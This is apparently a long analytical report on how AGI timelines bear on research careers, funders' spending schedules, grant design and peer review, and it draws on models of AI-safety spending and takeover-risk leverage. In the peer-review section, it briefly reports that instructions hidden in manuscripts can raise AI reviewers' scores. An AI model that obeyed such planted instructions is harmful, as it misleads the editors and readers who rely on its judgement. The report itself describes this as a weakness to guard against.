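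The respondents have also become secretive, and several no longer discuss current projects at conferences or list future directions at the end of a paper. In one case, a research group told a visitor about a problem it had worked on for months, on the understanding that they would solve it together without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the group a complete AI-generated proof. This is the mechanism Nesov described, with a person's unfinished question as the prompt. But the group got nothing for choosing the question, and if that is the usual result, people will stop writing such questions down.

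Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to get more credit for understanding, judgement and communication, and less for priority and publication records. They also want hiring to take account of talks, discussion and oral examination as well as papers. A department could start doing this in its next hiring round. Until enough departments do, a young researcher who shares a good question takes a personal risk for the benefit of others.

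### Work that pays off at any date

Some work is worth starting whether AGI comes in 2028, in 2045 or never. Of this work, choosing research questions takes the fewest resources. Tilloy finds that the best public models now beat most theoretical physicists at technical work but are still worse than the best researchers at finding good questions and getting out of dead ends. He doesn't expect this to last. *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026), by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, also gives reason to doubt that it will. It reports that only seven weeks before it was written, mathematicians had said AI could carry out research but not direct it, and that a Fields medallist had since left academia for OpenAI on the day of winning the medal. One person's change of job proves little about what AI can do, but researchers can't safely plan a career on the assumption that people will always choose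 the questions.

Choosing questions makes sense whether AGI comes early or late, but for a different reason. A laboratory that spends three months deciding what to study loses little if AI does it better in 2028, and otherwise the decision shapes its next ten years. A clear question also records what people want to know and why, which they may have to tell even a very capable AI. The work includes saying what would count as an answer, since AI agents are much better at reaching a stated goal than at noticing that it was the wrong one.

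Data that take years to collect are the clearest exception to the advice to wait. No tool can make a ten-year study of children's health take five, and nobody can go back in 2032 to measure a glacier as it was in 2027. If AGI arrives in the fourth year of a study, it will have four years of observations to analyse, and will probably analyse them better than the people who planned the study could have. A study that starts a year late also ends a year late, whereas better tools can often make up for a delay in other kinds of research.

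The argument applies only to records of things that change or disappear. Simulated data, annotations on old texts and anything else a computer can produce on demand will be easier to produce later. Even in a long study, researchers can keep the raw readings and spare samples and leave the most laborious coding and cleaning until better tools are available. But they have to check early that the instruments work, because a fault found in year eight may have ruined the first seven years of data.

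Tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't written down, also disappears if nobody records it. A technician may know which batches of a chemical fail in damp weather, or how to tell a real signal from a loose cable. A mathematician knows which approaches to a problem don't work, but papers rarely mention them. One survey respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain tops. Every plank is sound, but someone who has never been in the valley won't understand why the bridge has to stand where it does.

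Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so this kind of knowledge is among the things they are most likely to lack. An AGI with a laboratory could rediscover much of it by experiment, given time and materials, but it could not recover the reasons for a decision that only two people remember. Recording the knowledge is easier, and takes a few hours of interviews, some video of the work and a log of failed attempts, with AI to transcribe and index it all. This usually has to happen before somebody retires or leaves, which is easier to predict than AGI. In mathematics, some people may leave early, and people who expect a machine to replace them may not want to help train it. A laboratory that wants their knowledge should give them credit for it and a say in who may use it.

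## When funders should spend and on what

A foundation can save this year's money for 2035, which a researcher can't do with working hours. If it invests $10 million now, it may have more to give later, and each dollar may buy more research once AI does much of the work. But AGI could arrive before the foundation spends the money, leaving less for its grants to change.

If grants made after AGI are worthless, waiting a year to spend is worthwhile only when the investment return outweighs the chance that AGI arrives during that year. The LEAP experts' 22% chance of AGI by the end of 2040 works out at just under 2% a year, so a return of 2% is enough. The 58% average of the main forecasts is about 6% a year, which is close to what a cautious foundation might earn. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at around 50%, so on their forecast a foundation would have to double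 its money in a year.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation from July 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should do most of their spending during the intelligence explosion. They reject the assumption that money loses its value when AGI arrives. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced in transformative AI. AI that fully replaces human workers would also remove the hiring bottleneck that makes organisations slow to grow. A funder could then have AIs research biodefence, or neglected subjects that need mostly thought, such as population ethics.

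The argument about returns depends on the argument about labour. Returns that large are likely mainly if AI transforms the economy, so they are of little use to a donor who can't spend the money well after that. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on slow, real-world learning that more AI thinking can't speed up. The two also say that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

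Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from August, reports that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which makes grants itself, prefers 30–50%, mainly because many future donors already hold shares in AI companies. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of a field's funding for the year. If that $1 billion and the $100 billion a year that future donors would give both grow tenfold first, the donor's share falls to 1%. Manifund adds that new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, so funding them now creates better giving opportunities later.

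The first of these reasons applies more to political campaigns than to research, because a vaccine trial is just as useful when someone else has funded a different one. The second applies fully to research, since a laboratory that doesn't exist in 2029 can't use a large grant in 2030 unless AI can staff and run it.

### A model of the best spending rate

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, turned the problem into equations. They imagine a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. The simplest version of their model has four parts:

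- **Money** *M* grows at the interest rate *r* and falls with spending *x*: d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*.
- **Research** *R* grows with spending, but with diminishing returns: d*R*/d*t* = *x*<sup>0.3</sup>. Doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much progress.
- **Success** has an S-shaped relation to research: *Q* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*l*(*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>). Extra research makes little difference far below the threshold *R*<sub>0</sub>, a large difference near it and little again far above it. The constant *l* sets how steep the curve is.
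- **The aim** is to choose *x* for every year so as to maximise ∫ *p*(*t*)*Q*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*.

The full version adds a second stock, influence over AI developers, which loses half its value in under three years and gets more expensive as others compete for it. It also discounts later success by 2% a year, mostly to allow for other catastrophes. A computer then searches for the best spending schedule. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures are approximate, and the post's text gives slightly varying figures for a hard problem.

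| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

AI safety funders were then spending at most 3% a year. A funder should always spend faster if the median AGI date is earlier. If the problem is harder, it should spend more slowly when AGI is decades away, so that its money can grow until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but faster when AGI is only a few years away, because otherwise it won't get there at all. Even then it shouldn't spend everything at once, because of the diminishing returns.

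The model's roughly 40 inputs were rough when Cook chose them and are now old. Cook reports spending "at least five minutes" on each, sometimes only that long. More than half of the wealth behind the starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the next month. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it ignores research paid for by others. This would be a much bigger problem for a general funder, since other people pay for nearly all the research in most fields.

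One result supports keeping a reserve. If the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and can spend 20% of its money in that year, the model's measure of success is 56% higher than with no warning.

### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage considers which date to plan for. A planner should multiply the probability of each date by the leverage an effort would have if that date were correct. The note estimates only leverage, for three scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated.

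In the 2027 scenario, a current American front-runner builds AGI first, and improvements in software drive a fast intelligence explosion. Governments and most industries have barely adopted AI, and safety donors are rich but can't spend most of their money in time. By 2035 AI has had a decade to spread, progress after automation is probably slower, and China has a substantial chance of leading. By 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety field has had 20 more years to learn.

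The leverage of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. In the note, Mia and Will each estimated that value separately by multiplying the chances of clearing four hurdles, given no takeover and that the earlier hurdles have been cleared.

| Hurdle | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
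| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as printed** | **0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14** | **0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043** |

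By Mia's estimates, the future is worth 1.29 times as much on the 2035 date as on the 2027 date. By Will's, it is worth 1.54 times as much, which gives the note's headline range of 30–50%. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so the future is worth about 1.75 times as much on the 2035 date as on the 2045 date, not 1.93 as printed.

The note attributes the low value for 2027 mainly to extreme concentration of power. But the estimates for that hurdle alone would make the future only 5–8% more valuable on the 2035 date than on the 2027 date, a smaller difference than the estimates for either values or reflection would make. This is partly because both authors count milder concentration of power under values.

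If 2027 and 2035 are equally likely, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should plan for 2027 only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks well-informed researchers and policymakers who can start at once plausibly meet this condition, because skilled people are the scarce resource if the date is early. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028, with little time to start organisations or train staff. A later date gives money time to grow, and a slower intelligence explosion might let funders hire human-level AI researchers for an extended period. The note therefore advises funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively suggests 2045.

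If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, a reduction of 0.65 to 0.77 points on the early date is enough to overturn this advice. A funder who agrees with Daniel Kokotajlo that full automation of AI research is more likely than not in 2027 might therefore have to plan for the early date. Forethought also says that its estimates could easily have put 2027 ahead if they had been made on a different day, so the 30–50% figure is a weak reason to prefer either date.

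### What carries over to other research

Both the model and the note are about AI risk. The method of multiplying probability by leverage works for any funder, but the 30–50% doesn't apply to one that pays for cancer trials or medieval history, because those projects don't become more valuable when AI is less likely to take over. The advice about people and money carries over better, since any field needs years to turn a large budget into trained staff and working laboratories. Cheap AI labour would help most with theory and data analysis, and much less where researchers must wait for patients or harvests. Saving is mainly an option for endowed foundations, because public agencies usually have to spend their budgets within a fixed period.

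*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, a post that grew out of Cook and Corlouer's project, addresses a problem closer to a general funder's. It divides projects into fast ones, which do all their good in the first year, and slow ones, whose benefits last. In research, a comparison of two existing drugs is fairly fast if hospitals act on it, while basic biology is slow.

In the post's first example, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run. A slow project that does one unit of good in its first year therefore does 20 in total, as it would if its benefits faded by about 5% a year. If the benefits also stop when AGI arrives, and the chance of AGI is 2% each year, the slow project's expected total falls to about 15 units. At 6% it falls to about nine, still well ahead of the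 fast project's five. The fast project wins only if the chance of AGI is above about 14% a year. Most of the main forecasts are far below that, but the earliest ones are far above it.

A funder can also pay for the step that AI won't speed up. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives the example of cultivated meat. If AI solves the technical problems, regulation becomes the obstacle, and policy work is then a better use of money. The same reasoning favours clinical trial networks over another search for candidate drugs.

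### Grants, budgets and training places

A funder's view of when AGI will arrive also affects the kind of award it makes. Nobody has tested the settings below, but they follow from the lead times.

| Instrument | AGI by 2030 | AGI in the 2030s | AGI after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant length | One to three years, or longer if the holder can change the plan | About five years, with freedom to change methods | Five to ten years |
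| Staged awards | Yearly reviews, and one after any major advance in AI | Reviews every two or three years | One review halfway |
| Computing and AI labour | A large part of the budget, which holders can expand by moving money from salaries | A growing part, reset at each review | An ordinary equipment cost |
| Long-lived data collections | Start now and keep raw data and samples | Start now, with ten years of funding | The same, plus money to replace instruments |
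| Training places | Support current students to the end; make new places shorter or broader | Keep numbers up; teach students to direct and check AI | Keep numbers up |

**Grant length.** A five-year grant that begins in 2027 ends in 2032. If AGI comes by 2030, a fixed work plan is a bigger risk than the grant's length. A team with secure salaries and permission to change its methods could use AGI for the last two years, while a team required to deliver a particular piece of software would spend them finishing it even though it was no longer needed.

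**Staged awards.** Suppose the ten-year grant the foundation is considering costs $1 million a year and would be pointless after AGI. A review at the end of 2030 would let the foundation save the remaining $6 million if AGI had arrived. The expected saving is about $0.4 million on the LEAP experts' forecast, $1.3 million on the average of the main forecasts and $4.4 million on Lifland and colleagues' forecast. (The first two figures assume an equal chance of AGI each year.) But good staff leave when their jobs depend on the outcome of a review. If losing them costs the project $0.5 million, the review is worth having on the second and third forecasts but not on the LEAP experts'.

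**Computing and AI labour.** At the rate of OpenAI's heaviest users, $23,000 a day, a $500,000 grant would last three weeks. A funder that expects AGI soon therefore can't treat AI as a minor expense. It should promise money and let the researchers choose the model later, since this year's best model may be obsolete by the grant's second year. Donated credits are welcome but usually tie the project to one supplier.

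**Long-lived data collections** deserve the longest commitments at any date, because a gap in a series of measurements can't be filled later. AI projects are already drawing on past collections. One American programme will apply AI to more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes and spacecraft, and another will use genetic data from the Million Veteran Program.

**Training places.** An American doctorate that starts in 2027 ends in 2032 or 2033. If AGI comes first, the student has lost some years but may still have learned a good deal. If a funder cuts doctoral places and AGI doesn't come until 2055, the field lacks experienced people throughout the 2030s, and more money later can't produce them quickly. Deep cuts are therefore unwise unless the funder is very confident that AGI will come early.

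### What funders changed in 2025 and 2026

The largest change is in the United States. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes awards, shared data, computing and autonomous laboratories from more than 15 agencies. The first 278 projects came from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in 18, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The Department of Energy (2026) reported another $800 million from partners, including computing credits and access to AI models. Google contributed $40 million of this in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to AIP.

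The U.S. government is shifting research money towards AI while the total shrinks. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the $5 billion will come from existing agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), and that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The NSF's social science directorate made only 91 new awards in 2026, compared with about 800 in a usual year, and none in more than 30 subjects, including sociology. The cuts are not a response to AGI forecasts, and Haldane (2026), in *Where to even begin?*, attributes them to politics.

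The White House also wants to change how agencies choose projects. Its July report on American science recommends putting individual scientists before institutions. AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* lists prizes, faster grants and a "golden ticket" that lets a risky proposal bypass ordinary peer review. Agencies had 90 days to submit plans, according to the University of Washington, and must follow the guidance in their budget proposals for 2028. According to the earliest forecasts, AI could be doing most AI research before those budgets take effect.

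UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced eight changes to grant assessment in September 2026 and wants to halve processing times by 2031. It will make larger and longer awards for work on government priorities. This suits a late date for AGI, though UKRI's stated aim is to reduce the burden on applicants. It will also test having staff reject weak applications before review, and compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made.

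Another body, CRANE, had already gone further and used AI to reject half of the applications in a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, after a backlash, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

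The clearest case of a funder spending faster partly because of AI is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient mainly did this because it expects more donors in future, which will make the best opportunities scarcer. A secondary reason is that safe transformative AI could make the world so much richer that it needs less aid, which favours spending a fixed budget sooner. According to the post, two of the people behind the decision, Alexander and Otis, have different AI timelines, but they could agree to spend faster without agreeing on a date.

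### Whether a better forecast would change a decision

That agreement supports what some people in AI policy have argued for years, that work on timelines is overrated. They say surveys and recent progress have already shown that AGI deserves serious attention, and that another survey won't persuade those who still disagree. Most sensible actions, such as testing AI systems and training capable officials, are the same whether AGI is 10 or 25 years away. Even people who correctly expected a new capability have often found that knowing the date did little to help them prepare.

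The usual reply concerns expensive projects that are useful only if AGI comes within a certain period. If the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles, a funder can justify paying twice as much for a project useful only in that case, which can decide whether a large project goes ahead.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the earlier model to measure how much a better forecast helps a funder. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder that moves from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one, and changes its spending to match, improves its chance of success by up to 40%. Moving the other way improves it by about 20%. A shift in confidence of less than ten percentage points, or from 40% to 60%, makes almost no difference.

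So the objection applies to small refinements but not to large disagreements. Cook's two medians are close to the dates that Lifland and colleagues and Ege Erdil now defend, although the first was five years away when Cook wrote and is now about one year away. The percentages also measure success at making AGI safe, so they don't measure how much a general research funder would gain.

Such a funder can find its threshold before paying for forecasting. In the example of fast and slow projects, the threshold was a 14% chance of AGI a year. If the funder's estimate is 3% and no plausible study would raise it above 6%, a study won't change its choice. If its advisers' estimates range from 5% to 40%, finding out why they disagree could be worth more than another grant.

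## Papers, peer review and archives

A research paper announces a result, shows that somebody has checked it, explains it to other researchers, earns its authors credit and leaves a record for later readers. AI is changing some of these functions much faster than others, so a foundation choosing whether to fund a journal platform or a data archive needs to know which functions its money would support.

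| Job | What AI does now | What AGI would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing | Turns lab notes into a manuscript in under an hour | Results could appear as soon as an experiment ends |
| Checking | Writes many reviews, and proofs that a computer can verify | Every claim could get a full check, though repeating an experiment would still take time |
| Explaining | Edits prose and answers questions about a paper | Readers could get an explanation suited to what they already know |
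| Crediting | Makes it easy to produce papers that count towards promotion | A list of papers would reveal little about the person named on them |
| Preserving | Extracts claims and results from old papers | AI could repair and convert old files, but not recover data that nobody kept |

### Most of the delay comes before peer review

Research on AI shows how slowly papers announce results, because AI changes while researchers are writing about it. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 papers and preprints from 2023 to November 2026 that tested large language models. The median paper appeared 474 days, or 15.6 months, after the release of the newest model it tested.

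Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model studied in 1,809 cases, and in 91.1% of them the successor was already out when the paper appeared. That share rose from 68.9% in 2023 to 97.0% in 2026, even though the median age of the models fell slightly in the last year. The same delay does more damage when companies replace their models faster. However, a successor isn't always better at the task in question, and the old result may still hold.

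Most of the delay came before the journals received the manuscripts. Gabashvili separated the time before and after receipt for 545 journal articles. The tested model was already a median of 299 days old when the manuscript arrived, and publication took another 137. Even with instant peer review, readers would have seen results about a model nearly ten months old. For 80.6% of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the manuscript was submitted.

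The earlier delay could come from late adoption of new models, ethics approval, slow writing or rejection by other journals, and the dates don't show which. The models tested in preprints were somewhat newer, with a median age of 218 days. But the difference between preprints and newly submitted manuscripts was no longer statistically significant once Gabashvili allowed for more of the papers' characteristics, including which model was tested.

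These figures are for an extreme case, because few subjects go out of date as quickly as language models. A study of medieval land ownership, for example, would be no less useful after 15 months. The sample is also limited, since more than three-quarters of the papers concern health and only a third of the journal articles gave a date of receipt. Within health research, though, the result looks solid. The health papers in Gabashvili's sample had a median of 14.2 months, the same as Kim and colleagues found in a separate analysis of 5,343 medical papers.

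A funder that speeds up review can reduce only about a third of the delay. AI that runs the tests and drafts the paper could shorten the rest without any change at the journals, but they would also receive more papers.

### Submissions have doubled in two years

The preprint server arXiv, where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work before review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on the server's blog, reports 40,363 for September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. Growth also sped up within those two years. Data & Society gives a figure of 26,000 for September 2025, which implies an increase of 26% in the first year and 55% in the second.

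Volunteers screen these papers, and September's submissions produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. October still set a record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the rule, but the limit probably can't do much. Most researchers never wrote two papers a month, so it restricts only the heaviest users, and growth can also come from many people each writing a little more. Under a separate rule, authors who leave in invented references, or a chatbot's note telling them to fill in the real numbers, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026).

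Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to volunteers' spare time. Avasthi also argues that people who use AI to get from question to result in days still choose the questions and judge the answers, so their work is still human science. This is a fair criticism of a permanent cap, but Boboris presents the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Removing it now would mostly shift the sorting from moderators to readers.

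Preprint counts don't show how much of the growth comes from AI. *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, has better evidence because its editors can see the papers they reject. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from 2021 onwards through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Submissions had risen by 42%, and papers with heavy AI writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. The baseline period runs until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so the true rise may be larger.

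Most of the extra papers were bad. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that editors rejected the great majority of AI-written ones without sending them to reviewers. Readability, on a standard formula based on the length of words and sentences, fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. The formula can't measure the quality of an idea, but the drop contradicts the common belief that AI at least makes papers easier to read. Teams outside English-speaking countries and newcomers to the field were the most likely to need AI's help and used it most, but it didn't improve their chances.

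Gartenberg and colleagues attribute the growth of AI writing to publishing incentives as much as to the technology. It grew more at business schools that had changed their publishing habits in 2005, when a list of approved journals appeared. Rules about AI use seem to have little effect by comparison. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) found that AI-assisted writing grew at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy.

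Detection software can't easily make the rules enforceable. An independent test cited by Gartenberg and colleagues found that Pangram's rate of false accusations was below one in 1,000. At arXiv's present volume, it could still wrongly accuse up to 40 honest authors a month. The editors report only overall trends and avoid judging individual papers.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Reviewers have also begun to delegate their work to AI. Requarth (2026) reports in *The next unit of science* that AI wrote 21% of this year's reviews in full at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine learning conference. At *Organization Science*, over 30% of reviews show some AI involvement. Much of this happens in secret. Many journals restrict AI tools but reviewers use them anyway, which *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls "shadow AI".

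The strongest evidence for AI's thoroughness comes from eLife, a biology journal that publishes its reviews. In *Science should be machine-readable*, Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter (2026) describe OpenEval, a system they built and ran on the journal's whole archive of about 16,000 papers. It broke the papers into nearly two million claims, grouped the claims by the result they support, and judged each result supported, unsupported or uncertain. For the 2,487 papers with public reviews, the team compared OpenEval's judgements with the reviewers' (described in Stougiannou's 2026 summary of the paper). On average, OpenEval assessed 93% of a manuscript's claims, while the human reviewers assessed 68%. Where both gave a judgement, they agreed 81% of the time.

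AI covered more of the claims than the reviewers did, but AI had drawn up the list, and nobody had asked the reviewers to work through it. A reviewer who ignores a routine claim about sample preparation and spends two pages on the central experiment may have done the better job. The 81% agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because most claims in published papers are sound. If both sides approved 90% of the claims at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The test therefore shows that AI can be complete, which is useful when a paper has 100 claims and two busy reviewers, but not that it can find the most important flaw.

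A trial at a cardiology journal has a similar limitation. *AI as a peer reviewer* compared 41 AI reviews with 77 human ones for the same 40 manuscripts, without telling the graders which was which. The AI reviews scored 13.20 in total and the human ones 11.35, across seven qualities such as focus, balance and politeness. But a review can be well written by these measures and still be wrong. The AI also recommended major revision for 59% of the papers and rejection for the rest, so an editor can't use its recommendations to decide what to publish.

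Other weaknesses matter more as journals rely more on AI. At *Organization Science*, AI reviews concentrated on theory and neglected data. *Just Ask the Model* collects evidence that results vary between models and over time, and that instructions hidden in a manuscript can raise its score. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but seldom the same ones. If every journal used the same model, a paper that fooled it at one journal would fool it at the others too.

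How much science would lose if human review got worse depends partly on how much review changes papers now. *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026) used a language model to compare preprints with their journal versions. The claims became more cautious in 8.4% of cases, became more confident in 4.2%, and kept the same degree of confidence in the rest. A critical review on PREreview, a site for commenting on preprints, casts doubt on those percentages because the same model found such shifts in 25.5% of a smaller test set. Even if the figures are right, they don't cover the other half of review's job, keeping bad papers out, because the study includes only preprints that a journal later accepted.

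NEJM AI, a medical journal, has tried combining human and AI review. For a few invited papers, an editor reads the manuscript independently, two language models write separate reviews, and a statistician works with an AI on the numbers. The process took seven days from submission to provisional acceptance. This looks like a good arrangement for the next few years, though a journal that invites its papers doesn't have to handle a flood of weak submissions.

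AGI would presumably remove most of these faults of judgement, but however intelligent a reviewer is, it can't tell from a manuscript alone whether someone measured 200 patients or made the numbers up. It would need the raw files and a record of where they came from.

### The Riemann proof: certain before anyone understood it

Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof contains all its evidence. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A computer checks every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing extra. The parts they have to read are short, however long the proof is. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on 21 November.

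Nobody could have read all 17 million lines by then, since at 30 seconds a line that would take about 70 years of full-time work. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, which Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading that version at the same pace would take four months, which is long but feasible for a small group.

With the Riemann hypothesis, the guarantee that the steps are correct came first, and the explanation still has to follow. Three years earlier, the order was the opposite. In 2023 four mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, explained their proof of an important case of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in an ordinary paper. Within three weeks, volunteers had translated the argument into Lean and found a minor error. According to Requarth, the result now exists in two forms that can't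 replace each other, because the paper conveys the ideas and the Lean version guarantees that the steps are correct.

A journal that received this proof would have little left to check, but it could still commission an explanation of why the argument works, which parts are new and what else they might prove. More than half of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey would refuse to do this "proof digestion" as their only work. If journals want people to do it, they will have to treat a good explanation of someone else's proof as a major publication.

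To keep the proof checkable, an archive must store the 17 million lines, the exact versions of Lean and its mathematics library, and something able to run them. Lean and the library change constantly, and a file that passes today may fail in a few years because a definition has moved.

Few other fields can copy the method because, as Requarth notes, logic can't verify an empirical finding. The nearest equivalent in biology or economics is to rerun the analysis from the original data, which catches mistakes in the calculation but not in the measurement.

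### Papers that a machine can run

Several groups want to publish research in a form that makes such reruns routine. Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter propose that authors publish their results as structured data, separate from the narrative that interprets them. A milder proposal in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, is that authors add a machine-readable summary they have verified themselves.

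The structured part might contain a claim graph. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, built claim graphs for ten eLife papers with an AI research platform, as eLife's *Exploring AI’s potential for improving research engagement* reports. Each claim is a single sentence linked to its data and code, and to the claims it depends on. If a claim fails when somebody reruns the analysis, every claim that depends on it automatically comes into doubt. The graph can also expose weak points that are hard to see in a paper's narrative. *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (2026) describes a headline finding that rests on a parameter choice two levels down.

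More ambitious designs turn the whole paper into something an AI can use. Gabashvili mentions two from 2026. Liu and colleagues, in *The last human-written paper*, propose Agent-Native Research Artifacts, research records meant for AI agents from the start. Paper2Agent, which Miao and colleagues described in *Nature*, converts an existing paper into an AI agent. It packages the paper's code as tools the agent can run, so a reader can ask for the same analysis on new data without learning the software.

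Gabashvili suggests a package with the protocol, code, outputs, evaluation dates and exact model versions. If a hospital wanted to know whether a 2025 comparison of diagnostic chatbots still held, an AI could use the package to rerun the original cases on current models and publish the result as a new version. That could take an afternoon instead of 15.6 months. It would work only if the authors could legally share the cases and the answers weren't in the new models' training data.

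The evidence so far comes from small trials. Mainen's platform extracted 173 claims and did about 90% of the work without human help. In a pilot with the company QED Science, software matched eLife reviewers' comments to a paper's claims, and the reviewers marked about 80% of the matches as accurate. Some comments didn't fit any claim, and these may include the most important kind, such as an objection that the authors asked the wrong question.

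Researchers have also not agreed on what counts as a claim. Mainen's graphs have about 17 claims per paper, while OpenEval found about 125. A journal that requires authors to tag their claims now may be choosing a standard that nobody will use in five years.

The OpenEval team argues that structure should come first because organising science after publication is cumbersome. That is true with today's tools, but AI is learning to do this work. eLife adds that papers are too long for language models to take in many at once, a limit that current models have largely overcome. If AGI arrives by 2030, it will be able to turn any old PDF into a claim graph, but it won't be able to link the claims to data and code that researchers threw away. Preserving data and code is therefore a safer use of effort than labelling claims.

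Requarth objects to automated writing even if it works perfectly, because scientists often discover while writing that one result doesn't follow from another, or that they have framed the problem badly. PaperOrchestra, a Google system, turns lab notes into a manuscript in about 40 minutes, which removes the weeks of writing in which scientists make these discoveries. This would matter less if AGI did the thinking as well. Until then, researchers who skip the writing may understand their work less well.

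### Credit when papers are cheap

Universities count papers and citations because good ones used to be hard to produce, but neither count is reliable now. Authors who adopt AI upload 36% more preprints than those who don't, according to research that Gartenberg and colleagues cite, though more productive people may also be quicker to adopt AI. Spinak's *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI* describes an investigation that found more than 80,000 false citations in the data that publishers register for their articles. These citations raised other people's citation counts, and readers wouldn't have noticed them because they weren't in the articles themselves.

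Anyone can catch that fraud by comparing the registered references with the printed ones, if both are open. There is no such simple test for whether a person deserves credit for a paper that AI mostly wrote. Institutions could instead reward contributions that remain scarce, such as a dataset other people use, a careful review or a question that turned out to matter. This would require more detailed records than an author list, which doesn't show who chose the question and who only ran the AI.

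### Must people keep reviewing?

In *Peer Review 2027*, which grew out of a meeting in Florence in November 2025, Munger and eight other social science journal editors call peer review "an essential and irreplaceably human component of social science". They argue that people should put more effort into evaluating research as AI takes over more of it.

They reached this view by comparing four possible futures for publishing. An unsigned review of the manuscript, *Peer Review* (2026), lists them:

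- **Let it Rip.** Everyone uses AI as they please.
- **Shut It Down.** Journals try to keep AI out altogether.
- **Only Editors and Reviewers Get To Use AI.** Authors have to work without it.
- **Increase AI Production, Increase Human Evaluation.** Authors use AI freely, and people spend more time judging the results.

The editors prefer the last option. In a blog post also called *Peer Review 2027*, Munger argues that bans on authors' use of AI would collapse because the temptation to cheat is too strong and journals can't prove AI use the way they can prove plagiarism. But authors who work faster with AI would overwhelm reviewers, so journals may also need submission fees, with exemptions for those who can't pay. Munger's group has considered a hard limit on submissions per author but has not yet endorsed one.

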